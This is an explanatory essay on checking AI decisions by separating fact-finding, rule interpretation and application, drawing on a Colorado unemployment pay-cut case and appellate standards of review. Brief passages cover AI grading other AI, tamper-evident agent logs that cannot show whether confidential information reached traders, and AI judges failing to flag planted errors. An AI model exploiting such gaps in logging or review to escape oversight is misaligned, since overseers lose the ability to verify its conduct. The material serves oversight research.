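# Checking the facts and the rule separately in the oversight of AI decisions

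## The steps inside an AI decision

Many decisions consist of applying a rule to a case. A benefits office decides whether a claimant qualifies, and a website decides whether a post breaks its policy. Whoever decides has to settle what happened and then whether the rule covers it. AI systems now do this work too, either alone or assisting a person. They also grade other AI systems' conduct against written rules. Oversight means checking such decisions and correcting the wrong ones.

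Establishing facts and applying rules call for different skills. A clerk can know the law well and still misread a pay slip. A large language model, a program that generates text, tends to mix the two in its answers. A user asks whether a claimant qualifies and gets back one fluent paragraph containing facts, rule and answer. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model answering in a single pass has to work out simultaneously which facts it needs, whether it has them and what follows from them. The legal expert systems of earlier decades handled facts and rules separately. Their builders wrote each statute as a decision tree with a node for each fact that mattered, and when a fact was unavailable the system deferred. But the trees were brittle, and writing them took so much expert labour that the approach never scaled.

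Unemployment insurance in the United States illustrates the steps. It pays a temporary income to workers who lose a job through no fault of their own. A worker files a claim explaining how the job ended, the agency asks the employer for its side, and an adjudicator asks either of them further questions where the accounts conflict or leave something out. Gathering this information is often most of the work. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) had Colorado adjudicators review a sample of past claims from workers who had quit. The adjudicators chose to ask for more information in 87% of them.

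### A pay cut, taken apart

Afane and colleagues studied whether AI systems hold back when facts are missing. In one of their cases, a worker quits on May 15, within a week of a pay cut. The employer had lowered the hourly rate from $35 to $25, citing budget constraints, and said the cut was permanent. The prevailing local rate for the job is $32 to $38. Under the rule, the worker gets the benefit only if the cut was "unreasonable" and the worker objected to it and did not accept the new terms.

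The *record* is the case material before anyone summarises it. Here it would be the worker's claim form, the employer's reply, pay slips, notes of phone calls and wage data for the area. The *description* is the statement of what happened that somebody draws from the record and gives to whoever judges the case. The few sentences about May 15 in the last paragraph are a description, and somebody had to decide that the local wage range belonged in them. The description step is the work of turning the record into the description, including noticing which facts are missing.

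*Rule interpretation* means settling what the rule means before applying it to any one case. In the pay-cut case, the statutory paragraph in the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment's *Colorado Employment Security Act 2021* (2021) requires the agency to consider whether the employer cut everyone's pay or only this worker's, the state of the economy, the employer's finances, and whether others in similar work agreed to the reduction. The agency may also consider other factors. The requirement that the worker objected is not in the statutory paragraph but in the guidance that Afane and colleagues reproduce, although they describe both requirements as statutory. An interpreter therefore has to put the rule together from the statute and the guidance, then decide whether "objected" means that the worker must have protested to the employer or whether quitting within a week is enough. The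 answer should be the same for every worker who quits over pay.

The *application step* is the decision whether the described facts meet the rule. Lawyers call this a mixed question because it involves both fact and law. An example is whether it was unreasonable to cut this worker's pay by $10 an hour, almost 29%, to a rate $7 below the bottom of the local range. Somebody could know every fact and understand the rule perfectly and still have to decide that. The *verdict* is the result, either eligible or ineligible.

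### Why there is no verdict yet

If "objected" means protested to the employer, the pay-cut case is missing a fact. The material doesn't show whether the worker protested to the manager or left without saying anything.

Afane and colleagues express the point in set notation. Let R be the set of requirements that the rule imposes and F the set of facts in the case. The information gap is

G = {r ∈ R : r is not satisfied by F},

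and a system should decide only when G is empty. Read literally, the formula catches too much. If the record contained a note in which the worker gladly accepted $25, the requirement of an objection would be unsatisfied, but there would be no gap: the worker would simply lose. What the authors are after, as their surrounding text makes clear, is a requirement on which the facts give too little support to decide. So each requirement needs three possible states: met, failed or open. A verdict of "eligible" needs both requirements met. A verdict of "ineligible" needs only one of them to have failed.

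Because of this asymmetry, a missing fact sometimes does not matter. If the cut was plainly reasonable, the worker loses whether or not they protested, so nobody needs to ask about that. But the pay-cut case includes no information on whether colleagues took the same cut or accepted it, and the only evidence on the employer's finances is the employer's own remark about the budget. Both requirements are therefore unresolved, and the right response is to ask for the missing facts.

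Reviewers of human adjudicators already work this way. In the March 2012 revision of its handbook for auditing state unemployment decisions, the US Department of Labor instructs reviewers to mark the application of the law as "Questionable" when the adjudicator failed to obtain critical facts, because without them nobody can establish whether the law was applied correctly. If the agency made a reasonable and documented attempt to get the information and the worker or employer never answered, the adjudicator may decide on what is in the file without losing marks. An open requirement is thus a reason to ask before deciding, and procedure determines how long to keep asking.

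### One wrong verdict, four causes

Suppose the full facts show that the worker emailed the manager to protest on the day of the announcement, nobody else's pay changed, and the employer was making a healthy profit. On those facts the worker has a strong claim and the correct verdict is "eligible", but an AI system returns "ineligible".

The AI may have had a wrong fact. If the description gave the local range as $22 to $28, the new rate of $25 would sit in the middle, and the worker would look like someone who quit over ordinary pay, which counts against a claimant under a different provision of the same Colorado act. People also make this sort of mistake. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) compares the reasoning of judges with that of OpenAI's GPT-4o and counts factual errors separately. It includes a judge who thought a defendant might be living in Nebraska only because of imprisonment, although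 both parties had lived there all their lives, according to the case materials.

A fact may have been missing from the description. Perhaps the email was in an attachment and whoever wrote the description left it out, or the claim form had no question about protests and the worker never mentioned one. Either way, the system found no objection in the description and took that as proof that there was none. The first problem requires a correction to the description and the second a change to the agency's questions, but a reviewer who has only the description cannot tell which problem occurred.

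The system may instead have misread the rule. Under the Colorado paragraph, losing overtime or shift differentials (extra pay for unpopular hours) is unreasonable only if the employer had guaranteed them. A system that wrongly applied this condition to basic pay would reject the worker for having no guarantee of $35, and then reject every other worker in the same position.

Finally, the AI may have had the facts right and understood the rule, but applied the rule incorrectly. It could have treated the employer's talk of budget constraints as decisive and given no weight to the fact that only one worker took the cut.

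The output is the same word in each case. A reviewer who knows the correct verdict learns that something failed, but cannot tell from the output whether to fix the summaries, the questions, the reading of the statute or the weighing. The system's stated reasons may help if they are complete and their facts are true, but the reviewer has not yet checked either condition.

A real pay-cut case went wrong in a similar way. Deborah Rulon, a Colorado supermarket worker, quit after her employer cut her pay by 80 cents an hour. The state's Industrial Commission denied her benefits because it found she was dissatisfied with prevailing pay and with her supervisor. In *Rulon v. Industrial Commission* (1986), the Colorado Court of Appeals overturned the order and awarded her full benefits. It relied on undisputed testimony that the manager had cut her pay because of scheduling problems and doubts about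 her reliability, and on the Commission's finding that nobody had warned her. The court held that the Commission had applied the wrong provision and that cutting her pay without warning was unreasonable. If the Commission had instead got her wage wrong, its order would have had the same result, and the remedy would have been to correct a number.

Correct verdicts can hide errors too. Suppose the description omits the email, but the system wrongly treats any resignation as an objection. The two mistakes cancel out and the worker gets the money. *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025) includes such cases in its classification of model errors, which covers right conclusions from false premises, right conclusions from incomplete premises, and wrong conclusions from sound premises. A reviewer who checks only verdicts will miss mistakes that cancel out, and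 the same mistakes may lead to a wrong verdict for the next claimant.

### Where the same steps occur

The most obvious setting is AI that makes decisions about people. The standard warning is an automated system that Michigan deployed in 2013, before the current kind of AI. It falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment fraud, and Magesh and colleagues report that some faced fines of up to $100,000. Afane and colleagues attribute the failure to missing evidence, because the designers had given the system no way to recognise when it had too little evidence, so it decided anyway. Many people lost wages or tax refunds before the errors came to light. The Department of Labor allows states to automate some narrow decisions, but only where the facts lead to a single conclusion, which in effect means that the step of applying the rule is trivial. Otherwise, an adjudicator must step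 in.

In other places, AI prepares the case and a person decides it. Gizmodo, in *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, reported on a plan in Nevada for a system that would analyse transcripts of unemployment appeal hearings and recommend a decision to a human referee. A referee who follows the recommendation without reading the transcript, which is the record of the case, also accepts the AI's description of the facts, possibly without noticing. In the tool that Magesh and colleagues built for Colorado, by contrast, one model suggests topics that need following up, another drafts questions for the worker or the employer, and the adjudicator edits them. The tool helps to fill gaps in the record but does not recommend a decision.

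AI also grades or monitors other AI. In constitutional AI, a training method from the company Anthropic, a model judges which of two answers better fits a written principle, and those judgments shape the model under training. The record here is the two answers, which may be short enough to judge without a summary, but the rule still needs interpreting. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) use the principle "minimize harm" as an example. A model may read harm as physical injury only, or may include hurt feelings and damaged reputations, and it may switch between these readings unpredictably. The researchers add that these training methods don't explicitly check whether a principle applies to the situation.

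When one AI system works from material that another has prepared, its decision again depends on how the facts were described. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) put AI models in the role of judges and planted an error in counsel's material. The judges adopted the error in only 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%). They named and corrected it 9% of the time under plain instructions and 25% when the instructions spelled out their duty. In most rulings, they neither adopted the error nor flagged it. The judges had access to the correct record, but the low adoption rate does not show that they consulted it, because they may have remembered the case from training.

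### One check or several

An overseer with limited time can check the verdict by forming a view of the case and comparing it with the system's decision. This is quick, and it catches errors from any source if the overseer has the right facts. But an overseer who works from the same faulty description as the system will tend to reach the same verdict. The overseer can instead check the description against the record, the interpretation against the text of the rule, and the application against both. This takes longer, and it assumes that the steps are separate enough for somebody to check one without redoing the others.

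The Department of Labor chose a version of separate checking for its human adjudicators. The scoring form in *UI Report Handbook No. 401* (2019) allots up to 15 points each for the facts from the worker, from the employer and from anybody else, 45 for law and policy, and 10 for the written decision. A decision needs at least 95 points to pass. If an adjudicator in the pay-cut case never asks about an objection, the decision gets 10 points instead of 15 for the facts from the worker and at most 30 for law and policy, so its total cannot exceed 80. It fails the review even if the verdict later turns out to be right. Should the overseers of an AI system also check each step separately, or is one good check of the verdict enough?

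## How courts review facts, law and the step between them

American appeal courts check the parts of a decision separately, and they check some parts much more strictly than others. In a trial court a judge, sometimes with a jury, hears the witnesses, finds the facts and applies the law to them. If the losing side appeals, a panel of other judges reads the transcript, the exhibits and the lawyers' arguments, but hears no witnesses. The panel applies a *standard of review* to each part of the decision, which is a rule on how readily it may replace the trial court's answer with its own.

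### Four standards

Questions about what the law means get *de novo review*, in which the panel decides the question afresh and owes the first answer no deference. Suppose the pay-cut case had gone to a trial judge, who read "objected" as requiring a written protest. If the panel thinks a spoken protest is enough, it applies its own reading, however sensible the judge's was. The panel still works from the existing record and doesn't hold a new hearing.

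A trial judge's findings of fact get *clear-error review*. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), a panel may reject a finding only if it has considered all the evidence and is firmly convinced that the judge made a mistake. A plausible finding stands even when the panel would have weighed the evidence differently. The premise, from the same court's *Cooper v. Harris*, is that evidence often permits two views. Suppose the worker testifies to having protested, the manager denies it, and the judge believes the worker. A panel that finds the manager slightly more convincing has to leave the finding alone. It could reject the finding if the judge had overlooked an email in which the worker cheerfully accepted the new rate.

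Courts mostly review the factual findings of government agencies under the *substantial-evidence* standard, which asks whether a reasonable person could have reached the finding on the evidence in the file. In principle this is a little more lenient than clear-error review, because a court may be firmly convinced that the agency was wrong and still accept that a reasonable person could have agreed with it. In practice the two standards are hard to tell apart. In *Dickinson v. Zurko* (1999), the Supreme Court found no case, other than the one it was deciding, in which a reviewing court had conceded that the choice between them would have changed the result.

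*Abuse-of-discretion review* applies where the law gives the first judge a range of acceptable choices, such as whether to admit late evidence or how to punish a lawyer for a frivolous filing. The panel may overturn a choice only if it falls outside that range or rests on a legal mistake or a clearly mistaken view of the facts, not because the panel would have chosen differently. *Not Shaken, Not Stirred* (Newman, 2026), a senior federal appeal judge's history of the subject, cites a 1990 Supreme Court ruling that found this standard indistinguishable from clear-error review. The two standards are equivalent for the factual part of a discretionary ruling.

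So the most important difference is between de novo review, where the reviewer decides the question afresh, and the other standards, where the reviewer has to find something wrong with the first answer before overturning it.

### A $2.76 million claim for $5,000

The U.S. Supreme Court's *U. S. Bank N. A. v. Village at Lakeridge, LLC* (2018) is the leading modern example of dividing a decision into parts for review. Lakeridge was a bankrupt company with two large debts, more than $10 million to U.S. Bank and $2.76 million to its owner, MBP Equity Partners. It proposed a reorganisation plan that would have reduced both claims, and U.S. Bank refused. A bankruptcy court can impose such a plan over one creditor's refusal, but only if another affected group of creditors agrees, and the agreement of an "insider" does not count. MBP was an insider because it owned Lakeridge.

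MBP therefore tried to transfer its claim to someone who wasn't an insider. Kathleen Bartlett, a member of MBP's board, offered the claim to Robert Rabkin, a retired surgeon, for $5,000, less than a fifth of a cent on the dollar. Rabkin bought it and agreed to the plan. He and Bartlett were in a romantic relationship, and U.S. Bank argued that he was an insider too.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a unanimous court, separated three questions that the bankruptcy judge had faced.

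- *Which test applies?* The bankruptcy statute lists some insiders, such as directors, and courts have added others. The Ninth Circuit, the appeal court for the western states, counted an unlisted person as an insider only if two conditions held: the person was as close to the company as the listed insiders are, and the deal was not at arm's length. The choice of test is a question of law and gets de novo review.
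- *What happened?* The bankruptcy judge found that the couple lived apart and did not pay each other's bills, and that Rabkin had bought the claim as a speculative investment. These are findings of fact and get clear-error review.
- *Do the facts meet the test?* This is the mixed question, and the parties disagreed only about the standard for this one.

U.S. Bank wanted de novo review, arguing that such a general test needed further legal development. Lakeridge wanted clear-error review, arguing that the answer depended on the details of one transaction. The Court held that the standard depends on what kind of work the question involves. The appeal court should normally decide afresh if applying the rule means developing principles that other courts will use, and defer if it means sifting the details of a single case.

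An arm's-length deal is one that two parties make as if they were strangers. Kagan wrote that whether Rabkin and MBP had done so was "about as factual sounding as any mixed question gets". Judges had used the phrase "arm's length" for decades without needing to elaborate it, and a fresh review of Rabkin's purchase on appeal would have given other courts very little guidance. The Court applied clear-error review and let stand the ruling that Rabkin was not an insider.

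According to a footnote in *Lakeridge*, an appeal court that defers on the mixed question should still decide afresh whether the bankruptcy judge misunderstood what "arm's length" means or invented a new test for it. It may also refine the standard if bankruptcy judges start to diverge. But it may not redo an ordinary application of the right test to properly found facts.

One weakness of the decision was that the Court had agreed to rule only on the standard of review and took the Ninth Circuit's test as given. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by three colleagues, doubted that the test was right. A director is an insider however fair the deal, and she questioned why a director's partner should escape the label because a deal looks fair. Under a different test, the mixed question might have been more legal, which might have changed the standard of review. Sotomayor also noted that Bartlett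 had approached only Rabkin and that there was no evidence they had negotiated the price.

If the test was wrong, the careful review of its application was wasted, so the order of checking matters. The rule also determines which facts the judge needs. Under a test based only on how close the two people were, the judge would have needed to know far more about the relationship and far less about Rabkin's investment motives. In *Pullman-Standard v. Swint* (1982), the Supreme Court therefore held that when a trial judge's findings are unsound because the judge misread the law, the appeal court should normally send the case back rather than find the facts itself, unless the record permits only one answer. The Colorado court in Deborah Rulon's case could award benefits outright because the testimony about her pay cut was undisputed.

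### Who is better placed to decide

The idea of looking at the kind of work involved goes back to O'Connor (1985), the majority opinion in *Miller v. Fenton*. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that when Congress has not settled the matter and an issue falls between pure law and simple historical fact, whether courts treat it as law or fact has at times depended on which judge is "better positioned" to decide it. A trial judge who watched a witness answer questions knows things about that witness that a transcript doesn't record, while an appeal court sees many similar cases and can keep the law uniform.

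*Anderson*, decided the same year, contains the fullest argument for deferring on facts. Bessemer City, North Carolina, had hired a 24-year-old man as its recreation director over a 39-year-old woman who was a schoolteacher. The trial judge found that she was better qualified and that the men on the hiring committee were biased against her. The appeal court read the same record, decided that the job was mainly about athletics, and concluded that the man was better qualified. The U.S. Supreme Court thought both readings plausible, so it reinstated the trial judge's findings.

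One disputed point was whether the committee had asked the man, as it had asked her, how his spouse felt about the job. The committee's only woman had made a "comment" to him about his new bride. The trial judge thought it was a joke, but the appeal court treated it as proof that the committee had questioned him too. Justice Byron White, writing for the Supreme Court, observed that it was impossible to tell from the written record which court was right, but that the committee member's tone of voice when she testified might have settled the question.

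White gave three reasons for deference besides demeanour. Trial judges become good at finding facts because they do it constantly. Repeating their work on appeal would add very little accuracy and take up a great deal of judges' time. And the parties have already put their effort into persuading one judge, so it is too much to make them persuade three more. White offered no figures for these claims about how well courts work. They are plausible for a court that has just held a trial, but weaker for a decision-maker that has only read the file, as an AI system usually has.

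In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City*, the justices disagreed about findings based entirely on documents, which an appeal judge can read just as well as a trial judge. White's opinion extended the same standard to these findings. Blackmun agreed with the result but declined to endorse that extension. A year earlier, in *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (1984), the Court had taken a middle position, applying the same standard to documents but giving less force to the presumption that the trial judge was right.

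Deference also depends on the trial judge having reached the findings independently. The judge in *Anderson* had asked the winning side's lawyer to draft the detailed findings, and the appeal court thought this justified a closer look. The U.S. Supreme Court was also concerned about judges signing findings written by the winner, but it accepted these because the judge had first set out the essential findings, let the city respond at length, and then issued a text that differed considerably from the lawyer's draft.

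Newman suspects that whether appeal courts decide a question afresh often depends on how much they want a clear rule. Police officers need to know in advance what counts as "probable cause" for a search, so appeal courts decide that question afresh and build up guidance. Nobody expects a precise rule for every way of being careless, so appeal courts mostly leave negligence to the jury or the trial judge. Both questions concern what a reasonable person would think or do, and the wish for a clear rule explains the different treatment better than a count of the facts in each case would, though Newman says the pattern needs more research.

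### When a constitutional right depends on the facts

Judges sometimes examine the facts for themselves even after someone else has found them. *Bose* began with a 1970 review in *Consumer Reports*, which said that the sound of instruments heard through a Bose loudspeaker "tended to wander about the room". Bose sued, and because the courts treated the company as a public figure, the First Amendment's free-speech guarantee required it to prove "actual malice", meaning that the magazine knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

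After a 19-day trial, the judge found that the sound had moved only along the wall between the speakers. The engineer who wrote the report testified that this was what he had meant by "about the room". The judge did not believe that an intelligent man could use the words that way, and concluded that the engineer must have known the sentence was false when the magazine published it.

The Supreme Court held that appeal judges must examine the whole record and decide independently whether it proves actual malice with convincing clarity, even though what somebody knew at a certain time seems to be a question of fact. A judge or jury that wrongly finds actual malice punishes lawful speech, and the limits of the rule become clear only as courts apply it to one case after another. The Court accepted the trial judge's purely factual findings, including that the engineer's explanation was not believable.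 But a poor explanation at trial did not show that the engineer had noticed the mistake years earlier, so Bose lost.

*Miller v. Fenton* is similar. Police in New Jersey questioned a murder suspect for 58 minutes and lied to him about the evidence. He confessed, then went into a stupor. Federal judges had to presume that the state courts were right about such facts as how long the questioning lasted, but had to decide for themselves whether the confession was voluntary in the constitutional sense. O'Connor gave two practical reasons for this. First, once the underlying facts are settled, the state judge has no real advantage in deciding whether the confession was voluntary. Second, interrogations happen in secret, and courts are understandably reluctant to throw out a confession that seems true. High stakes and a known temptation to err are both reasons for a second, independent decision.

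### Rulings since 2024

Three recent cases have tested the *Lakeridge* approach, two of them about immigration. In *Wilkinson v. Garland* (2024), an immigration judge had ruled that deporting Situ Wilkinson would not cause his son, a US citizen, enough hardship to meet the statutory standard. Congress had barred courts from reviewing such rulings except on "questions of law". The Supreme Court held that applying the hardship standard to settled facts is a mixed question, and that a mixed question counts as a question of law for this purpose, however much factual detail it involves. Six appeal courts had held the opposite, as the American Immigration Council noted in *Supreme Court Rules in Favor of Judicial Review of Mixed Questions*.

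If every mixed question is a question of law, *Lakeridge* seems unlikely to survive. Newman thought that *Wilkinson* cast doubt on it until *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025) removed the doubt. *Bufkin* concerned veterans' benefits, where the claimant wins any point on which the evidence is roughly balanced. The U.S. Supreme Court divided the agency's task into weighing each piece of evidence and then judging whether the evidence as a whole is roughly balanced. Justice Clarence Thomas held that the second step was "at most a mixed question", according to Fed Circuit Blog, and so heavily factual that it gets clear-error review. The veterans pointed out that probable cause is also a mixed question and gets de novo review. According to the law firm Wiggin and Dana, Thomas answered that probable cause is a constitutional matter and depends on what a hypothetical reasonable person would think. Two justices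 dissented.

The latest ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Urias-Orellana et al. v. Bondi, Attorney General* (2026), isolates the application step almost completely. Douglas Urias-Orellana fled El Salvador with his family after a hitman shot two of his half-brothers and vowed to kill the rest of the family. Men threatened him repeatedly and once assaulted him. The immigration judge believed his account, and the family accepted the legal test, under which death threats amount to past persecution only if they are menacing enough to cause significant actual suffering or harm. The only remaining question was whether the facts met the test, and the immigration judge ruled that they did not.

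Appeal courts had split on how to review such a ruling. By the Supreme Court's count, five applied substantial-evidence review to the whole determination, while six decided the legal part afresh, though not always consistently. The justices unanimously chose substantial-evidence review for the whole determination. The agency's answer now stands unless any reasonable adjudicator would have to reach the opposite one. The Court also explained how its ruling fits with *Wilkinson*, which concerned whether a court may review a decision at all and left open how closely it should look.

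Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued that asylum decisions consist mostly of fact-finding, and that even a judge who believes the applicant has first had to assess credibility. That is a weak reason to defer to the immigration judge on what follows once everybody accepts the testimony. A stronger reason is that in 1996 Congress wrote into law nearly the same deferential standard that the Court had applied to a similar asylum decision in 1992. Even so, the 1992 case is not a close match, since it was largely about whether guerrillas would persecute a man because of his political opinion, which is closer to a question of fact. Another drawback of the ruling is that two immigration judges could reach opposite answers on identical undisputed facts, and an appeal court might have to uphold both.

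The government agreed, however, that courts should decide afresh what the legal test for persecution is, which is a pure question of law. The family had not challenged the test, so the Court did not review it.

### Canada and England

Canada draws the lines slightly differently. *Housen v. Nikolaisen* (2002) concerned a man left quadriplegic by a car crash on a rural road. The trial judge held the municipality partly responsible for failing to put up a warning sign. The Supreme Court of Canada held that appeal courts should review questions of law for correctness, which is equivalent to de novo review. They may overturn findings of fact only for "palpable and overriding error", meaning an obvious mistake that could change the result. Mixed questions get the same deference as facts, unless the appeal court can identify a separate legal mistake in the trial judge's reasoning.

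The Canadian judges explained extraction with an example that fits the pay-cut case. If the law requires a judge to consider four things and she considers only three, she has in effect applied a different law. Colorado requires the agency to consider, among other things, the employer's finances. An adjudicator who never looks at them has made an error of law, while one who looks at them but gives them little weight has only applied the rule, and an appeal court following *Housen* would be slow to interfere. Extraction is harder than it looks in this example. The court split five to four, partly over whether the trial judge had left out a required consideration or had dealt with it without saying so.

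The English case of *Edwards v Bairstow* (1956) concerned two men who bought a spinning plant, sold it off in lots and made a profit of about £18,000. They owed tax on the profit if the deal was "an adventure in the nature of trade". A lay tribunal found that it was not. Courts could hear appeals from that tribunal only on points of law, and the tribunal had made no visible legal mistake. But the House of Lords, then the highest court, overturned the decision. It held that if the facts permit only one reasonable conclusion and the tribunal reaches a different one, a court should infer that the tribunal misunderstood the law. If the tribunal's conclusion is one that the facts reasonably permit, the decision stands.

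The English rule for appeals of this kind thus resembles American substantial-evidence review. Canadian courts defer on mixed questions by default, while American courts decide how much to defer based on the kind of work the question involves, unless a statute sets the standard. But in all three countries, an appeal court looks for a mistake about the rule hidden in its application, corrects any such mistake without deference, and otherwise gives the first decision-maker some deference.

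### Whether the line is real

In *The Myth of the Law-Fact Distinction* (2003), the American law professors Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo rejected the distinction on which this whole structure rests. They argued that questions of law and questions of fact do not differ in kind, because what a statute requires is itself a fact about the world. People find it out from evidence, such as the text and earlier rulings, just as they find out from payslips what somebody earned. On this view, a "question of law" is a factual question that the legal system has given to judges for practical reasons.

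American courts traditionally treated the content of another country's law as a fact for the parties to prove. In 1966 a new federal rule made it a question of law, which changed who had the final say on it without changing the foreign law itself.

Henry Monaghan, a professor at Columbia, had taken a more moderate position in *Constitutional Fact Review* (1985). Stating a general rule and identifying what happened in one case are recognisably different jobs. Applying the rule to the case falls between them, and Monaghan argued that we cannot work out who should do it by analysing the question, because that is a choice about allocating power. O'Connor cited Monaghan in *Miller v. Fenton* when conceding that the decision to label a question as fact or law is sometimes "as much a matter of allocation as it is of analysis".

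The critics can find much support in the case law. Newman finds four different approaches to mixed questions in American courts. He argues that applying a legal standard to facts is legal work however many facts there are, because each application makes a broad standard more precise. He also quotes Randall Warner, who objected that the most important factor in whether an appeal succeeds cannot depend on adding up the disputed facts. If Sotomayor was right about *Lakeridge*, rewording the test for insiders could change whether courts treat the same dispute about the same couple as mainly factual or mainly legal.

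But a line between law and fact can allocate power and still be useful, just as an age limit for driving is useful even though nobody changes in kind on the day they reach it. The line is a good one if it sends questions to people who will answer them well without too much time or expense. In the pay-cut case, the meaning of "objected" will govern every later claim, so a mistake about it would affect them all, and someone who sees many claims is well placed to settle it. Whether this worker complained to this manager matters to only one claim, and the best person to decide that is whoever can question them both. These differences remain even if Allen and Pardo are right that both questions are ultimately factual.

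This defence fails if the person assumed to be better placed is not, or if reviewers choose the label after deciding which result they want. It also assumes that the people on each side of the line can keep their own part separate from the other. Psychological evidence that values influence fact-finding calls that assumption into question.

### Mistakes that change nothing

When an appeal court finds an error, it must also decide whether the error affected the outcome. Under the *harmless error* doctrine, the decision stands if it did not. In the pay-cut case, the description might give the wrong date for the announcement, but the verdict stands if it doesn't depend on the date. A wrong local wage range, however, could make a reasonable cut look unreasonable. An error in the description that changes the verdict is a *material error*.

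Appeal judges cannot rerun the trial without the mistake, so they have to estimate its influence. In *Kotteakos v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court told them to ask whether the error substantially swayed the decision that the jury or judge actually made, not just whether the remaining evidence would have been enough. Even when the remaining evidence is strong, a jury may have convicted because of something it should not have heard.

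When it is unclear whether an error affected a decision, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. Since *Chapman v. California* (1967), prosecutors who benefited from a constitutional error at trial have had to show beyond a reasonable doubt that it did not affect the verdict. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), a veterans' benefits case, the Supreme Court held that a person challenging an agency's decision normally has to show that the error was harmful. A benefits claimant who never learns what was in the agency's summary would struggle to show this.

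Courts reverse for a few errors without asking whether the error affected the outcome. If the judge had a financial interest in convicting, the conviction is reversed however strong the evidence, because nobody can know how an impartial judge would have decided the case. *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943) sets a further limit for courts reviewing agencies. An appeal court may uphold a trial judge's correct result for a reason the judge never gave, but it generally may not do the same for an agency on a matter that Congress left to the agency's judgment. If an agency rejected the pay-cut claim because it misread the rule, the court will normally send the claim back for the agency to decide on the right ground, even if the court suspects the worker should lose anyway.

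## How the description of a case is made, and how it goes wrong

An appeal court works from a transcript and findings that somebody else wrote. A person or AI system that judges a case from a summary likewise depends on earlier work. A form, a camera or a computer log captures part of what happened. Somebody then selects from that record, puts the selection into words, draws inferences and notes what is still unknown. These steps overlap in practice, but each can fail in its own way, as the pay-cut case illustrates.

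- *Lost evidence* is a relevant fact that never entered the record. Suppose the worker protested to the manager in the car park and neither of them wrote it down. Nobody can recover this by reading the file more carefully, only by asking.
- *Omission* leaves out a relevant fact that the record does contain. The worker's email of protest is in an attachment, and the summary covers only the claim form.
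- *Loaded wording* states true facts in words that settle the question in advance. "The employer slashed the worker's pay" and "the employer made a budget adjustment" can describe the same $10 cut, but only one of them sounds unreasonable.
- *Invention* asserts something that the record does not support. The employer cited budget constraints, and the summary reports that the employer was losing money. A misread figure on a pay slip belongs here too.
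- *Silence treated as fact* turns a missing answer into a negative one. The claim form had no question about protests, and the summary states that the worker did not object.

Treating silence as fact is also a kind of invention, but it is harder to spot. A checker who looks for the source of "the employer was losing money" will find that the claim is weaker in the original letter, but one who checks "the worker did not object" will find no record of an objection, which looks like confirmation.

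### What a log can support

An AI agent, a system that carries out a task through a series of actions with software tools, usually leaves a log of what it did. Companies often make these logs tamper-evident, so that any later alteration would show. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that even an intact log may not be enough to settle the question an overseer has to decide.

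Janssen's main example involves two agents in one company. One may read confidential files about a deal, and the other may send messages to the trading desk. Each action is permitted, but information from the files must not reach the traders. The log records that the first agent read a file and that the second later sent a message, but not whether the message drew on the file.

A log supports a finding, on Janssen's definition, only if some procedure could take the log alone and return the right answer. Imagine two histories. In one, the message repeated a figure from the file, and in the other it was about lunch. Write E(h) for the log that a history h leaves behind and D(h) for the true answer to the question. If

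E(h₁) = E(h₂) but D(h₁) ≠ D(h₂),

then any procedure that sees only the log gives the same answer for both histories and is wrong about one of them.

Janssen concludes that the log must contain *typing*, which assigns events to the legal categories that matter, such as "confidential source" and "trading desk", and the *relation* on which the answer depends, here that the message derived from the file. The report applies the same analysis to whether protected data left a company's systems, whether a human could have intervened in time, and whether an agent's authority was still valid when the agent used it. Similarly, in the pay-cut case, a payroll system might record a new hourly rate and, a few days later, a resignation, but not that the worker quit because of the new rate.

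The criterion is only a minimum, because a log with types and relations may still be incomplete or false, as Janssen accepts. The argument also holds partly by definition, because Janssen defines a bare log as one without types and relations and then shows that it cannot supply them. Real logs often contain more. If the log included the full text of the message, a reader might recognise the confidential figure without a label, and Janssen allows for such equivalents. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how often ordinary logs fail to meet the criterion.

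Janssen has designed a test of the criterion. Three panels of experts would answer the same questions about the same cases. The first would get a plain action log, the second would get the log plus a graph showing what derived from what, and the third would get the log with both relations and legal types. Panelists could answer "cannot determine." If the first panel did as well as the third, the criterion would be false or trivial. As of the July 2026 report, Janssen had not yet recruited the panels and had no results.

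Better logging also carries a risk, because labeling a file "protected data" involves a small legal judgment. If the logging software gets the label wrong, everyone who later reads the log will see the mistake recorded as a fact.

### True facts, selected and worded

A description can consist entirely of true statements and still settle much of what the judge is supposed to decide. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) explains how this happens in the short stories that researchers use to test AI models on ethics. The writer keeps the details that plainly matter and leaves out incidental ones, such as the weather and the furniture. Verbs such as "steal", "lie" and "save" show what is at stake, and the story usually ends with an explicit choice. Readers also expect writers to mention things for a reason, so whatever remains looks relevant. Doing well on these stories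 therefore shows that a model can judge a case after someone else has selected the relevant details, but not that it can select them itself.

The researchers tested the difference in two experiments. In the first, they gave 12 stories from four published sources to six language models and 22 members of the public. Respondents had to list the morally relevant features of a story, weight them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each task.

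The second experiment used 12 new stories from an unpublished collection, so the models could not have seen them in training. The researchers had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language, and this time the stories mixed relevant features with irrelevant details. Both the models and professional philosophers answered, and 586 people compared the answers.

From such comparisons the researchers estimated a score, β, for each model, with the public's score fixed at zero. They used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that an assessor prefers the AI's answer to the human one is

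1 / (1 + e^(−β)).

A score of 0.33 thus means that the AI wins about 58% of the time, and a score of −0.35 means about 41%. These were the scores for finding the relevant features:

| Model | Published stories | New stories with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | no significant difference |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.24 | no significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | −0.35 |
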